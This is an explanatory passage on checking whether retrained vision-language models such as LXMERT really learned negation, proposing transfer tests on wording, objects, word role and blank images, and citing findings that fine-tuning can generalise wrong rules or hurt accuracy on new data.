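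Training can teach a model a rule that fails on similar questions. Swapping the names doesn't change the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?", but it does change the meaning of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models trained on only one of these patterns tended to apply its rule to the other, where they did worse than models trained on neither.

*CARETS* tested the retrained LXMERT on new photographs, but with familiar templates. Four further tests would help to show what it learned about negation:

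| What changes | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask "Is this picture free of apples?" | The model learned particular sentence patterns |
| Objects | Leave apples out of the added questions, then ask "Are there no apples?" | The model learned which answers go with particular nouns |
| Role of the trained word | Ask "Is there an apple with no leaves?" about a picture of one | The model reverses its answer whenever it meets "no" |
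| Image | Replace the photograph with a blank or unrelated one, or edit out the apples | If the answers rarely change, the model relies on the question alone |

A trained behavior that transfers to a new kind of edit may still be the wrong behavior. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) examined models trained to give low scores to captions that an edit had made false. The models also gave lower scores to edited captions that were still true. This effect transferred from swapped words to replaced words and vice versa, so the models had learned to lower scores for edits in general. A transfer test therefore needs both invariance and directional pairs.

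A model trained to pass these tests also needs testing on new images. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned a version of MedGemma-4B that had the lowest flip rate of any model on the Boston X-rays, at 3.3%. But its accuracy on the Spanish X-rays was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original model.

The check with blank images matters even when a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The way *CARETS* picks its false objects may make some nouns appear more often in questions whose answer is "yes", and 95,000 extra questions give a model many chances to learn which ones. If the retrained LXMERT scored well above 50% on the yes/no questions with blank images, part of its improvement would have come from this pattern.
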